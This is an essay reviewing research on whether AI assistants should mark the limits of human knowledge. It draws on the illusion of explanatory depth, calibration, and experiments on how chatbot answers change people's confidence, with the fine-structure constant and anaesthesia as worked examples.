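# Should AI assistants show where human knowledge ends?

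## What would it mean for an assistant to show what is not known?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in fluent, finished prose. Some of these questions have textbook answers, some are disputed among specialists, and some have no known answer, yet the replies can look much the same. Psychologists have studied how people come to overrate what they understand, and computer scientists have studied how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A related practical question is whether an assistant should point out where established knowledge stops.

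A small physics test shows how hard it can be to agree on whether an assistant has shown what is not known. The fine-structure constant is a pure number very close to 1/137. *Current advances*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes it as a measure of the strength of the electromagnetic force, which governs how charged particles and light interact. Physicists have measured the constant very precisely, but no theory predicts its value. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) compared a physicist's answers with those of ChatGPT 5.1, the late-2025 version of OpenAI's assistant. One question was whether a deeper law of physics can explain the constant. The physicist answered "we don't know yet". ChatGPT answered that nobody has explained it yet, but that it is "likely derivable from a deeper theory", such as string theory.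 Two experts marked ChatGPT's answer for correctness, one giving it 6 out of 10 and the other 10.

The study had eleven questions, five on α and six on gravitational waves, and these two experts' marks for ChatGPT's answers differed by only one or two points on all but one. That question was also the only one the physicist himself or herself answered with a plain "we don't know". Collins and colleagues give no reason for the split. The experts marked long answers, but the printed version is a summary that ChatGPT made, so the word "likely" may seem more important in print than it did to them.

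Still, two competent readers could judge this answer differently. A reader who checks whether it gets the state of knowledge right will accept "not yet explained". A reader who also checks whether the rest is true has a harder job, because physicists disagree about whether constants like α can be explained. The cosmologist Peebles (2024), in *The physicists philosophy of physics*, writes that current ideas offer no prospect of a definite prediction of α, and that a final theory might leave the constants at whatever values our universe happens to have. Schellekens (2008), in *The Emperor's Last Clothes?*, goes further. He quotes Richard Feynman's remark on where the number comes from, "Nobody knows", and argues that string theory permits so many different sets of laws that nobody could derive ours in full. By contrast, *Asymptotically safe quantum gravity and its phenomenology* (2026), a review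 of one approach to a quantum theory of gravity, counts 26 free parameters in the standard model of particle physics and describes how the approach could reduce that number, though many would remain.

So "likely derivable" is a defensible prediction, but a reader cannot tell whether "likely" reflects a consensus among physicists, the hope of one camp, or a guess by the model.

### Open, contested and settled

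An *open question* is one that nobody has an established answer to, not just one that a particular person or model cannot answer. A *contested question* is one that informed experts answer differently. For example, the origin of α is open, and whether anyone should expect to derive it is contested. *Settledness* is the degree to which evidence and expert agreement have fixed the answer to a question. *Perceived settledness* is how settled a reader believes the question to be. An assistant can get every fact right and still leave a reader believing a question is much more or less settled than it is.

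A *seamless answer* reads as complete and gives no sign of where established knowledge stops. To produce such answers, Collins and colleagues gave the same ChatGPT 5.1 ten papers from viXra, a repository for alternative views that mainstream physicists mostly ignore. They instructed the model to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream work. Asked about the deeper law, this version answered "Yes", went through ten derivations of α, from sphere packing to the golden ratio, and concluded that the number is neither mysterious nor arbitrary. Both experts gave the answer 1 out of 10. The non-physicists among the researchers concede that they could not have told the bad answers from the good ones without help. The researchers also concede that nobody is likely to run into this doctored assistant by accident. But the same underlying model wrote both sets of answers,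 and its fluency gave a lay reader no clue to how settled the claims were.

### Five reasons an answer may be missing

"I don't know" can describe at least five situations, and a useful reply is different in each.

Often the answer is known, but not to the user. Someone may ask when surgeons first operated in public on a patient under general anaesthesia. This happened on 16 October 1846, as Harvard Medicine Magazine's *What Happens to the Brain Under Anesthesia* recounts, and an assistant should simply give the date.

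Sometimes specialists know something that the model does not. Collins and colleagues asked several models to write up a discovery by LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. They had made up the discovery, and it contained two errors. A neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and LIGO could not detect such a massive system because the frequency of its signal would be too low. One or two models caught the first error and none caught the second. Newer models may well catch both. Better training can close this kind of gap without any new scientific discovery.

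In other cases experts disagree, as they do about whether a final theory would fix the value of α, and a useful reply explains who holds which view and why. Sometimes nobody knows the answer. *Knowledge of Knowledge* (Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of whether there is other intelligent life in the universe. Other questions have no answer because the question is flawed. The paper's example is "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?", to which the only sensible response is to ask which watermelon.

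Researchers often put several of these under one label. Amayuelas and colleagues collected 3,437 "unknown" questions, written by crowd workers, to test and train language models. Unsolved problems in science, history and other fields made up 12.7% of them, the smallest of six classes. The rest were questions about the future, counterfactuals, ambiguous questions, questions with a false assumption in them, and "controversial" questions such as how to describe happiness, which is more a matter of taste than a dispute among experts. A model could do well on such a collection mainly by learning to recognize these other kinds of question.

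The boundaries can also move. Schellekens recalls that Johannes Kepler tried to derive the sizes of the planets' orbits from a nest of regular solids. Kepler thought he was working on an open question, but no such principle exists, because the solar system is one among many and its orbits could have been different. Schellekens suspects that physicists who hope to derive every constant are repeating the mistake. If he is right, the question about α belongs in the same category as the watermelon example. If he is wrong, it is an open problem. Physicists cannot settle this, so an assistant cannot either, but it can tell the user that both are possible.

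### Why calibration is not enough

Much of the technical work on honest uncertainty in language models concerns *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. A model is well calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level. Calibration is desirable, but it is different from conveying how settled a question is.

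An assistant's confidence in a statement does not show whether the underlying question is settled. The statement "nobody has derived α from a deeper theory" deserves 99% confidence, although the question it concerns is wide open. Conversely, a model may be only 55% sure of a date that any archivist could confirm. If it says only "I'm 55% sure", the user cannot tell whether the doubt comes from the model's limits or from the state of research.

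The larger problem is that calibration applies only to the claims an answer makes, not to the ones it leaves out. Suppose an assistant explains a drug in ten statements, each with 99% confidence, and is right 99% of the time when it is that sure. It is perfectly calibrated, even if it never mentions that nobody knows how the drug produces its main effect.

*Hedges*, words or phrases such as "may" or "in this sample" that weaken a claim, do not show what is not known, because they only qualify what is on the page. *Abstention*, when a model declines to give a direct answer, does not show it either unless the model gives its reason. "I can't answer that" could mean that the model's training has a gap or that the problem is unsolved.

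The standard categories of uncertainty do not quite cover gaps in human knowledge. Amayuelas and colleagues distinguish uncertainty in the model, randomness in the data, and uncertainty in the meaning of the question, and they place their own work under the last. But the question of why α is close to 1/137 has a clear meaning and involves nothing random, and the model lacks the answer because the whole field of physics does.

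### Two ways to overestimate

An answer that doesn't show where knowledge ends could lead readers to overestimate how well they understand the subject, or how much humanity knows about it.

People can make either mistake without the other. Plenty of patients would happily admit that they have no idea how anaesthesia works, and would add that their doctors surely do. The authors on viXra who derive α from the golden ratio have the opposite problem: they can accept that established physics has no explanation and still believe that they have found one themselves. (Schellekens notes that a quick internet search turns up a handful of surprisingly accurate formulas for the number, and that having more than one undermines them all.)

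Psychologists have good evidence for the first error, which they call the *illusion of explanatory depth*, the tendency to think one can explain how something works better than one can. Those findings aren't evidence for the second error, because an experiment in which people overrate their own understanding of a mechanism doesn't measure how well they think experts understand it. Researchers have to ask them about that separately.

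### One question, two answers

General anaesthesia is a good example because it is so routine that most people would assume somebody knows how it works. Cockerill (2026) points out in *Your Brain Under Anesthesia Behaves Surprisingly Like a Worm's, Scientists Discover* that thousands of people go under every day, yet researchers still do not fully understand how the drugs work.

Propofol, a common injected anaesthetic, boosts GABA, a chemical that quiets nerve cells. The usual short explanation of anaesthetics mentions only this effect, but propofol also acts on other targets. In *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026) reviewed 310 laboratory studies and found that all but a few anaesthetics act on several targets with similar potency. Propofol reached half its maximum effect on the main GABA receptor at 5.4 micromolar, but did so at lower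 concentrations on an ion channel called HCN1 (4.2) and a nicotinic receptor (3.1). Potency in a dish does not establish which target makes a patient unconscious, but the other targets are hard to dismiss because Kale and colleagues cite work in which mice lacking HCN1 needed a 47% higher dose.

*General anesthetic modulation of a pentameric ligand-gated ion channel explored with simulations* instead names a single family of ion channels as the main target. That family includes GABA and nicotinic receptors but not HCN1, so the two accounts only partly agree. In *Single-Molecule and Super-Resolution Diffusion Quantification Unveils Reversible Enhancement of Lipid-Membrane Diffusivity*, Jepson, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed that anaesthetics make molecules in cell membranes move more freely, but they still call the molecular mechanism a mystery.

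Even a complete list of anesthetics' targets would leave a bigger gap, which is how drugs with quite different targets all switch off consciousness. *Common functional mechanisms underlying dynamic brain network changes across five general anesthetics* describes rival theories of what the drugs have in common. One theory is that communication breaks down within the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Another is that it breaks down between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deeper inside.

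Here is an invented seamless answer to the question "How does general anaesthesia work?":

> General anaesthetics work by changing how nerve cells in the brain communicate. Propofol, for example, attaches to GABA receptors and strengthens the effect of GABA, a natural chemical that quiets nerve cells. As activity drops and brain regions stop exchanging information normally, the patient loses consciousness. When the drug wears off, normal signalling returns and the patient wakes up.

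And here is one that marks the gap:

General anaesthetics change how nerve cells in the brain communicate. Propofol, for example, strengthens the effect of GABA, a natural chemical that quiets nerve cells. It also acts on several other targets at similar concentrations, and researchers disagree about which of them matter most. Brain regions stop exchanging information normally as the patient loses consciousness. Nobody has yet explained how these changes make the patient unconscious, although doctors use the drugs routinely.

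The first answer contains no obviously false sentence, but the word "As" hides a gap. It lets the reader assume that somebody has explained how a change in signalling leads to the loss of consciousness. The second answer is about fifteen words longer and no more timid. It contains no "may" or "might", and it states what is unknown as directly as it states the facts.

Whether assistants ought to write more like the second answer depends on four claims, and evidence for one does not establish the next. The first is that answers hide gaps, either by omitting them or by *overgeneralisation*, stating a finding more broadly than the study supports. The second is that this misleads readers. They might avoid being misled by discounting what a chatbot tells them, or they might fall into *automation complacency*, monitoring a machine less because it is usually right. The third is that disclosure helps.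 Readers who learn of a gap would have to move towards *suspension of judgment* on the open point, choosing to say "I don't know" rather than commit to an answer, without losing faith in the settled points around it. The fourth is that models can disclose gaps, which requires them to tell open questions from settled ones often enough that they do not present settled questions as open.

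## Why did people overrate their understanding before AI?

People overrated their understanding long before chatbots existed. *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), by the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, named this error the illusion of explanatory depth and introduced the test that most later studies of it copy. Their results, along with older criticism of textbooks and popular science, provide a baseline for judging AI assistants. An assistant has a new effect on people's beliefs only if it shifts them further than a search engine, a textbook or a magazine already did.

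### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants a seven-point scale for rating their understanding. They described what shallow, partial and deep understanding of a device such as a crossbow would include, so that everyone knew a 7 meant roughly an expert's knowledge. Participants then rated how well they understood 48 items, including a zipper and a can opener.

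According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants next wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how each of four items works and rated their understanding again. They then answered a diagnostic question that required understanding the mechanism. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) used the same procedure with a hand pump, asking how pulling the handle gets air into the chamber. Participants rated their understanding again, read a short expert explanation, and used it to reassess how much they had known at the start. Finally, they rated how well they understood the item after reading the explanation.

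People rated their understanding of things such as zippers lower after trying to explain them, and lower again as the tests went on. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, adds that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Gaviria and Corredor cite a moderate effect size of 0.49 standard deviations, which other researchers calculated from the second and third of Rozenblit and Keil's studies. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating after the drop is at about the 31st percentile of the ratings before it.

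This figure compares two opinions people hold about themselves. Researchers can calculate it without grading any explanations, and much of the later criticism is based on that.

### Why zippers and not capital cities

Rozenblit and Keil also tried the test on national capitals, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, the drop in ratings disappeared for procedures and was much smaller for facts and plots. If people were simply overconfident about everything, their ratings should have fallen by similar amounts on every topic.

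Ylikoski sets out the four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed. First, people confuse what they can see with what they remember. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out a good deal from the chain and pedals, and mistakes this for something they already knew. Second, people confuse levels of explanation. A person who can say that the brakes stop the car feels a sense of insight and assumes they also understand how the brake lines and pads work. Third, explanations have no obvious end. People can check whether they know the capital of Peru by trying to say it, but an explanation of a zipper could take two sentences or twenty, and it is hard to tell in advance which would count as knowing. Fourth, people get little practice at explaining how things work. They often retell films and cook pasta, so they know how well they tend to do, but they rarely explain a zipper.

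The last two causes best explain why people overrate their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, plots and procedures. Confusing levels of explanation is probably the most relevant cause to AI, because a short, fluent answer readily supplies the top level. A reader who learns that anaesthetics quiet nerve cells has learned something true, but may feel that the rest is just detail.

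Ylikoski reports that Keil sees the feeling of understanding as a signal to stop looking for further explanation. Full knowledge of anything would take far too long to acquire, so people need some sign that they know enough to get on with things. The feeling is useful for this even though it often comes too soon.

Psychologists have since proposed other causes, with mixed success. Gaviria and Corredor found that people overrate their understanding more on topics they feel they ought to know about. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) cites one of their examples, that people overestimate their grasp of inflation more than their grasp of the stock market. But when Gaviria and Corredor tested the idea again in 2024, on 255 students rating their understanding of events in their country's history, how desirable the knowledge was had no direct effect.

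Education doesn't reliably stop people from overrating their understanding either. Gaviria and Corredor describe work by Matthew Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics, such as how wifi works. Perhaps they remembered having once understood the material.

### Counting other people's knowledge as one's own

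In *Searching for explanations* (2015), Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil tested whether searching the internet leads people to overrate their understanding. One group looked up answers to questions such as how a zipper works, while another answered without the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as the weather or American history. The group that had searched rated themselves higher, although nothing they had looked up could have helped with the new questions.

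Fisher and colleagues gave both groups the same explanations but let only one group search for them, to test whether the searchers felt cleverer just because they had read good explanations. The difference between the groups remained, even when the search engine returned no useful results. It disappeared for questions about the participants' own lives, which the internet can't answer. In another of the nine experiments, participants chose among brain images to represent their own mental activity, and the searchers chose more active brains. Emmaline Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh repeated the main result in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability* (2023), finding that people who searched rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching.

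Fisher and colleagues conclude that people mistake access to information for knowledge in their heads. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the same may be true of anything people can easily get by asking an AI. Researchers have since run versions of Fisher and colleagues' experiment with chatbots.

In *Your understanding is my understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described made-up natural phenomena to participants without explaining them. Some participants were told that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others that scientists did not understand it yet. Participants rated their own understanding higher when they believed that scientists had the answer. The effect disappeared if the scientists were keeping the explanation secret, so it seems to depend on having access to other people's knowledge.

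This is the most useful of the early experiments for the question of how AI should treat the limits of human knowledge, because Sloman and Rabb varied what *anyone* knows and kept the participant's own information the same. Overrating what humanity understands is a different error from overrating one's own understanding, but the two are related. The evidence suggests that someone who wrongly thinks scientists have worked out how anaesthetics remove consciousness would also feel that they understand it slightly better themselves.

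Relying on other people's knowledge is not in itself a mistake. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, argues that science succeeds largely because scientists have learned to draw on other people's understanding. A patient can reasonably think "my anaesthetist understands this, so I needn't" about most of what happens in an operating theatre. This reliance becomes a mistake when nobody has the particular knowledge the patient is relying on.

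### What do the ratings measure?

Meyers and colleagues tested whether explaining a zipper shows people gaps only in what they know about zippers, as most writers on the illusion assume. They asked participants to explain one thing and then re-rate their understanding of everything on the list. In the first experiment, with 240 participants, ratings fell for the five devices people had not explained as well as for the one they had. The researchers then added a control group, who copied out a dull description of a bedroom. The third experiment mixed devices with natural phenomena and economic questions.

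| What participants rated | Before | After | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 2: the device they explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| Experiment 2: the other five devices | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| Experiment 2: all six, after copying text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3: the topic they explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| Experiment 3: the other five topics | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| Experiment 3: all six, after copying text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

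Trying to explain a zipper made people less sure about how snow forms, an unrelated topic. People also rated their understanding lower the second time even if they had explained nothing. This effect accounts for about half of the drop in the second experiment and most of the drop on the explained topic in the third, though the latter estimate is noisy because each person explained only one topic.

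This evidence has limits. Meyers and colleagues replaced the original training on the scale with a few lines of instructions, so their participants may have had a vaguer idea of what a 7 meant. Fewer people finished in the explaining group than in the copying group, which suggests that some gave up when asked to explain. The researchers also point out that a general tendency to give lower ratings the second time is hard to reconcile with Rozenblit and Keil's finding of little or no drop for facts and procedures.

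Still, these results make the narrow reading hard to defend. At least part of the drop looks like a general loss of confidence that starts with a failed explanation and spreads to whatever people rate next. The search experiments may show the reverse effect, since Fisher and colleagues found that ratings also rose on unrelated topics. A few easy successes could raise people's ratings on every topic, just as a failure lowers them. However, searchers' ratings stayed high even when they found nothing useful, which counts against this explanation. A before-and-after test with an AI assistant needs a comparison group that rates itself twice and does nothing relevant in between.

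Other critics argue that the question is ambiguous. "How well do you understand how a zipper works?" could refer to using a zipper or to how the slider forces the teeth together. If people think about use for the first rating and the mechanism for the second, their rating will fall even though they never overrated their understanding of the mechanism.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz had 83 students rate their understanding of fifteen objects and explain two of them, the zipper and the hand pump. Some students rated their general understanding, as in the original study, and others rated how deeply they understood the physical workings. The more exact wording made ratings drop much less after the explanations (a difference of 0.6 standard deviations across the two objects). The researchers say the illusion disappeared for the pump, but with so few students in each group, they could easily have missed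 a small one.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (Zemla and Corral, 2024) tested people's sense of understanding without asking them to explain anything. In the first experiment, 329 students saw pictures of 41 devices and rated how well they understood each one. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 among students who saw the devices whole and 4.22 among those who saw them opened up or in pieces. The ratings were lower for every device except the spray bottle. But seeing unfamiliar parts also makes people aware of their ignorance, so the second experiment, with 381 students, used no pictures. Before rating the devices, some students answered true-or-false questions about how other things work, such as whether scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Others answered questions about purposes, such as whether people use alarm clocks to wake up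 on time. The mechanism questions lowered the average rating to 4.84, compared with 5.10 after the purpose questions and 5.11 after no questions.

That gap of about a quarter of a point is a better estimate of framing's effect than the gap of more than a point with the pictures. But the mechanism questions were also harder, which may have lowered people's confidence in general. The near-identical scores in the other two groups suggest that people may think about purpose unless prompted to think about mechanism.

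People also overrate their understanding of political policies. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) found that after people explained in detail how a policy would work, they rated their understanding of it lower and took more moderate positions on it. Listing their reasons for supporting or opposing the policy had no such effect.

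Confusing purpose with mechanism can't fully explain the illusion, because Rozenblit and Keil also found it for earthquakes and tides, which have no purpose. Zemla and Corral note that it was only slightly weaker for these than for devices, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. The original training also made it fairly clear what kind of understanding participants were rating. Rozenblit and Keil warned some participants that there would be a test, and they report in a passage quoted by the blog Skeptophilia that the warning reduced the drop in their ratings but did not eliminate it.

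So the size of the illusion depends a good deal on how the question is worded. When people rate how well they understand anaesthesia, their answers may mainly reflect that they know what it is for. The confusion still matters outside the laboratory, where nobody clarifies the question. People who confuse what a drug does with how it works may well read a short answer and think they know both.

### From one's own understanding to the field's

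People who fail to explain how a zipper works discover the limits of their own understanding, but they don't learn how much engineers know. Sloman and Rabb told their participants what scientists knew, so they didn't find out what people assume when nobody tells them. There is less evidence on that, and much of it is about texts rather than readers.

Ylikoski argues that even scientists probably overrate what science understands. A scientist can check her own knowledge by trying to explain something, but she can't do this for colleagues in other specialisms, and she isn't competent to examine them. She has to rely on their reputation, and they have reasons to sound surer than they are. Laypeople are in this position in every field.

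Two of Ylikoski's other suggestions fit the cases of α and anaesthesia fairly well. He writes that scientists often support a theory for what it might explain one day, which makes it hard to tell what they think it explains now. Readers face the same difficulty with ChatGPT's statement that α is "likely derivable from a deeper theory". Ylikoski also thinks that people are seldom puzzled by familiar things and easily assume they understand them, which would help explain why so few patients wonder about anaesthetics. He presents these ideas as hypotheses and says he found little relevant research.

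A gap in someone's explanation isn't enough to show that they have an illusion of understanding. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) points out that scientific explanations are always incomplete. If every missing detail counted as an illusion, everyone would have illusions about everything. People have an illusion of understanding if they don't know that there is a gap or roughly where it is.

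Ludwik Fleck, a Polish physician and microbiologist, described how uncertainty and controversy drop out of scientific texts in *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935). Scientists write journal articles tentatively and in their own names. Handbook writers sift the articles and arrange them into an impersonal system. Popular writers then leave out most of the detail and, above all, the controversies. Fleck thought that specialists, in turn, get their ideal of certain, simple and vivid knowledge from popular science. This is plausible because specialists are laypeople in nearly every field but their own.

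Thomas Kuhn made a related complaint about textbooks in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that after each upheaval in a science, textbook authors rewrite its past so that earlier scientists seem to have been working on today's problems, and students see a steady accumulation of results. He thought this trained scientists efficiently. Kuhn was writing about old disputes rather than current ones, but a student who has never seen a settled view collapse has less reason to expect it to happen again.

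In *Accommodating Science* (1986), the rhetoric scholar Jeanne Fahnestock closely compared sentences in research reports with those in magazine and newspaper articles about the same findings. She showed how the articles dropped hedges and made claims sound more certain. She argues that researchers address doubts because they have to persuade their peers that a finding is valid, while journalists have to show that it is wonderful or useful, and the doubts get in the way. She used only a few examples, so her essay is better evidence for how this happens than for how often. Researchers have since counted overgeneralisations in AI summaries of studies, which gives a firmer basis for comparison.

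Lisa Scharrer and colleagues tested what readers came to believe, which Fleck, Kuhn and Fahnestock had not done, and called what they found the *easiness effect*. In *The seduction of easiness* (2012), they gave laypeople scientific arguments in versions that were easy or hard to follow. Readers of the easy versions agreed more with the claims, were more willing to rely on their own judgment, and felt less need for an expert. In *When science becomes too easy* (2017), they used real articles, some written for the public and some for specialists. Again, laypeople agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their judgments of them.

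*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* offers one reason why a clear explanation might lead people to overrate their understanding. Learners assume that if they follow a phenomenon at the observable level, they also understand the mechanism underneath. Rozenblit and Keil proposed the same confusion of levels for car brakes.

The easiness effect is the best evidence from before AI that smooth prose changes how people treat expert knowledge, but it leaves some questions open. Agreeing more with a claim isn't a mistake if the claim is true and well supported. Real popular articles also tend to contain fewer hedges than specialist ones, so the 2017 experiment can't separate the effect of easier prose from the effect of fewer hedges. And being confident in one's own verdict isn't quite the same as thinking the question is settled, because a reader can be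 sure that a claim is right and still know that experts are arguing about it.

Popular science can also lead people to underrate what is known. Koehler and Pennycook (2019), in *How the public, and scientists, perceive advancement of knowledge*, asked people to read about pairs of very similar studies whose results either agreed or clashed, and to say whether we now know more, less or the same as before. They were concerned that conflicting results leave the public feeling that researchers have learned nothing, when science often advances through such disagreement. Someone who follows news about diet and health could easily come to think that less is known than really is.

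It is therefore better to compare a chatbot's account of anaesthesia with a magazine article or encyclopaedia entry on the subject than with an ideal text that marks every gap in human knowledge correctly. Readers of each would judge how much scientists know about anaesthesia and how much they themselves know.

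## What do AI answers do to people's sense of what they know?

To measure how AI answers affect people's sense of their own knowledge, researchers have asked people how well they could explain a topic, how much they had learned about it, how many test questions they had got right, and whether they wanted to answer a question at all. The results depend on the measure. In one experiment, students who got an explanation from a chatbot overrated their ability to explain the topic themselves. In a much larger set of experiments, people who learned from AI summaries rated their own learning lower than people who used Google rated theirs.

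### The same text, with and without a chatbot

Aslanov and Felmer (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, ran the closest chatbot equivalent of Fisher, Goddu and Keil's search experiments. They gave 102 university students four general-knowledge questions, such as how zippers work, for which ChatGPT had already written detailed explanations. One group put the questions to a customised ChatGPT, which returned these explanations. A second group read the same explanations on a screen without knowing where they came from, and a third group got nothing to read. All the students then rated on a seven-point scale how good an explanation they could give, wrote one, and rated what they had written.

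Students rated their finished explanations lower than they had predicted, and the drop was largest in the chatbot group. It was 0.90 points larger than in the group with nothing to read and 0.54 points larger than in the group that read the same text. Reading the text therefore accounts for about 0.36 of the 0.90 points, a difference that could easily be chance in a sample this small. Getting the text from a chatbot accounts for the rest.

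The group that read the same text is an essential control, as in Fisher and colleagues' search experiments. Without it, a difference between chatbot users and students with nothing to read could come from reading a clear explanation rather than using the chatbot. All three groups rated themselves twice, so a general tendency to give lower ratings the second time can't explain the differences between them.

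But the groups that read the same text still differed in two ways. The chatbot users typed a question, and they knew the answer came from ChatGPT. Either could have raised their expectations. Adding a group that read the same text labeled as written by ChatGPT would separate the two explanations. The experiment also needs repeating with more people. Each group had only about 34 students, if the researchers divided them evenly, and the evidence for a difference between the chatbot and the same text on a screen was only moderately strong (p = 0.03).

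*Overconfidence without Understanding*, a preprint that appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the chatbot users wrote less accurate explanations than the students who read the same text directly. Ratings can drop sharply because someone's prediction was too high, or because they wrote a poor explanation and noticed. The chatbot users seem to have learned less from the same text and not to have foreseen it. Perhaps they skimmed, as people do when they expect to be able to ask again.

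In an earlier paper with a similar title, *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, Elsayed and Verheyen (2024) asked 170 students how well they understood the workings of ChatGPT itself. They didn't ask about topics ChatGPT had explained to the students, so the paper isn't evidence about the effect of its answers. The average rating was 4.17 out of 7. Ratings fell among the 80 students who then tried to explain how ChatGPT produces its responses, and rose among the other 90, who read a university's warning against handing in AI-written text. The warning dealt mainly with fraud, unreliable sources and the risk of detection, so it seems people can feel they understand a technology better after merely reading about it.

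### Learning less and noticing it

Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared AI summaries with ordinary web search in seven experiments, which had 10,462 participants in total, according to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). In most of the experiments, people used either a chatbot or a Google search to learn about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden. They could take as long as they liked, and then wrote advice on the topic for a friend.

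*Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025) reports that chatbot users felt they had learned less than search users. They also put less effort into their advice on the topic, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. In one experiment, 1,501 people who didn't know how the writers had learned about the topic found the advice from AI users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

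ChatGPT and Google might have shown people different information, so Melumad and Yun also controlled for content. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,979 people could type only one query. They all received the same prepared information, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google and saw either the standard results or an AI Overview, the summary that Google generates for a search. The summaries led to shallower knowledge in both experiments.

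These participants said they had learned less, and they wrote less substantial advice, so they don't seem to have overestimated what they had learned. This is some evidence against the idea that fluent text automatically makes readers feel well informed. Whether people feel they have learned something may depend partly on effort, and reading a summary takes very little effort.

It doesn't contradict Aslanov and Felmer's result, though, because the two teams measured different things. People can correctly report that they learned little about zippers in two minutes and still expect to explain a zipper better than they can. To find out whether people overrate their understanding, researchers have to compare each person's rating with how that person then performs, not just compare the ratings of two groups.

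Advice for a friend is also an indirect measure of knowledge. Someone who knows a fair amount about tomatoes may write only three lines because the task bores them. Hedrih notes that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice and that the first experiments used an imaginary situation, although the same pattern appeared in later ones, on topics that mattered more to participants.

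Melumad also describes an experiment with a chatbot that gave live web links alongside its summaries. Once participants had the summary, they had little motivation to open the links, and their knowledge was still shallower than that of people who used standard Google. When an assistant answers an open question, it could leave expert disagreements to the linked sources, but few readers will learn of them if few open the links.

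### Guessing one's own score

*Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Daniela Fernandes and colleagues in which people scored better with AI but overestimated how well they had done. The 246 participants, all in the United States, each answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on every question. They got about 13 right, roughly three more than earlier test-takers without AI, but thought they had got about 17 right.

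A second experiment had 452 participants, including a group who worked without AI at the same time. The researchers offered a bonus for guessing one's own score correctly, in case people in the first experiment hadn't tried hard enough. AI users still overestimated their scores, and their confidence was a poor guide to which of their answers were right.

People who score low on a test usually overrate their performance more than high scorers do, a pattern called the Dunning-Kruger effect. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from a Finnish research institute, reports that this pattern didn't hold among ChatGPT users, who overestimated their performance whether they scored low or high. It also reports that participants with higher scores on a measure of AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately.

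These people may not have overrated themselves, however. Most of them pasted the question into the chat and accepted the reply without much challenge. If they expected ChatGPT to get 17 out of 20, they would guess 17 for themselves too, whatever they thought of their own reasoning, and their mistake would be overestimating ChatGPT. ChatGPT alone outscored the people using it, so some of the shortfall came from participants who rejected good advice, but a guess about a joint score can't separate that error from overestimating ChatGPT. The study also required people to use an older version of ChatGPT on every question, and people who choose when to ask might judge themselves differently.

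Testing people later without AI avoids a score that combines their performance with the AI's. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with high-school students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT. They did better than other students during practice but worse on a later exam without ChatGPT, and they didn't recognise the decline.

### Giving up on "I don't know"

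Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied suspension of judgment directly in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers counted blanks, random typing and statements such as "I don't know" as suspending judgment, but counted a hesitant "green?" as an answer.

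People with a reliable assistant may say "I don't know" less often because they are sensibly taking good advice. To rule out this explanation, Marcoccia and colleagues used advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, on details that people rarely describe in writing and that the model almost always got wrong. For example, Monica drives a blue Toyota Aygo, but the model's answer was a Fiat 500. Three better-known models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also got Monica's car wrong, though they often answered the other questions correctly.

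In Study 1a, 314 people were given six questions and either worked alone or could ask the model about each one. Those working alone suspended judgment on 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those with access to the model. The model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b, with 310 new participants, used stored replies instead. In that study, people suspended judgment on 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

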